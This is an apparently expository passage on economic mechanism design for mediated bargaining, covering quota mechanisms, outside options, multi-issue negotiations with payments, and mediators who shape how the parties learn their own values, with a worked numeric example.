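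To set the quotas, the mediator must know how common each type is. If the compromise turns out to be unusually attractive in most disputes, the quotas force the parties to misreport this in some of them. The method also assumes that a party's types are independent across disputes. A firm that is strong in every negotiation because it has a rich parent company cannot reveal its strength by choosing which disputes to claim it in.

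A more serious difficulty is that parties may leave. Jackson and Sonnenschein let each party reject the whole set of decisions after seeing them, but rejection is rare when there are many decisions. Their proof fails if a party can opt out of individual decisions, because the party could then lie selectively and reject the results it disliked. They suggest slightly looser quotas as a remedy.

When the decisions come one after another, a party may leave partway through. In *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, Caro Burnett and Carrasco study two partners who repeatedly choose a joint action and privately learn their favourite each time. A partner who gets more say now has to accept less say later, which keeps the partners honest. But if both can leave at any time, the mediator cannot reduce a partner's future payoff below what that partner would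 get by leaving. Caro Burnett and Carrasco prove that the loss of efficiency then never falls below a fixed amount, however patient the partners are. If only one partner can leave, that partner eventually makes all the decisions.

### Packages with a price

Most later work on deals with several parts allows the parties to pay each other. Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, show that negotiators don't need a mediator who knows how the types are distributed. Every equilibrium is efficient if the negotiators can make sufficiently rich offers and know roughly how much a good deal could be worth in total, even if they don't know which combination of terms would achieve it. Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, support this with laboratory experiments and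 prove that every equilibrium is inefficient if the parties negotiate each good separately.

In the experiment in *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2021), subjects also needed to make offers on combinations of issues to reach agreement. Giving them more information about each other's values did not raise efficiency. It led to more agreements when little was at stake, but when more was at stake, subjects took more risks and disagreed about what was fair.

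These results support bargaining over issues together, but they do not show how well it works without payments. Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that there is little theory even for the case with payments.

### When the parties do not yet know their own values

All of these methods assume that the parties know what they want. In some disputes they do not, and a mediator can influence what they learn. Gottardi and Mezzetti give the example of Ken Feinberg, whom a US judge appointed in 2019 to help settle the claims of more than 13,000 people who blamed the weed killer Roundup for their cancer. The case raised new legal questions, so an experienced mediator could help each side judge what a settlement was worth.

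In this model, a seller may provide a service to a buyer at a price that the mediator sets in advance. Suppose the price is 0.5, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither party knows its own number yet. The mediator lets each party discover its number gradually, from the extremes towards the middle. Each first learns whether its number is 0 or 1, then whether it is 0.01 or 0.99, and so on. The first party to discover its number stops the process and decides whether they trade.

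At a price of 0.5, a buyer who learns that its value is 0.8 chooses to trade. The seller has not yet discovered its cost, so the cost must be between 0.2 and 0.8, and trade is efficient. A buyer who learns that its value is 0.2 refuses, which is also efficient. A buyer who does not know its value yet expects it to equal the price, so it gains nothing by stopping early. If it waits, it trades only when its value is higher than the seller's cost. The seller reasons similarly. Any price from 1/3 to 2/3 works in this example.

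Gottardi and Mezzetti's model has a price, so their theorem does not cover non-transferable utility. In the single compromise problem, however, a coin toss between the two favourites can replace the price. The first party to discover how much it values the compromise chooses between the compromise and the coin toss. If its value is 0.8, it chooses the compromise, and the two parties' values add up to more than 1 because the other party's is above 0.2. If its value is 0.2, it chooses the coin toss, and the sum is below 1. A party that does not yet know its value expects 0.5 from either option and does better to wait. The mediator thus achieves the first-best outcome, which no truthful rule can do when the parties know their values from the start.

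The procedure works only if the mediator can control how quickly the parties learn their values and the parties don't know too much at the start. Gottardi and Mezzetti show that it still works if each party begins with a little private information. If the parties fully know their values, Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result applies again.
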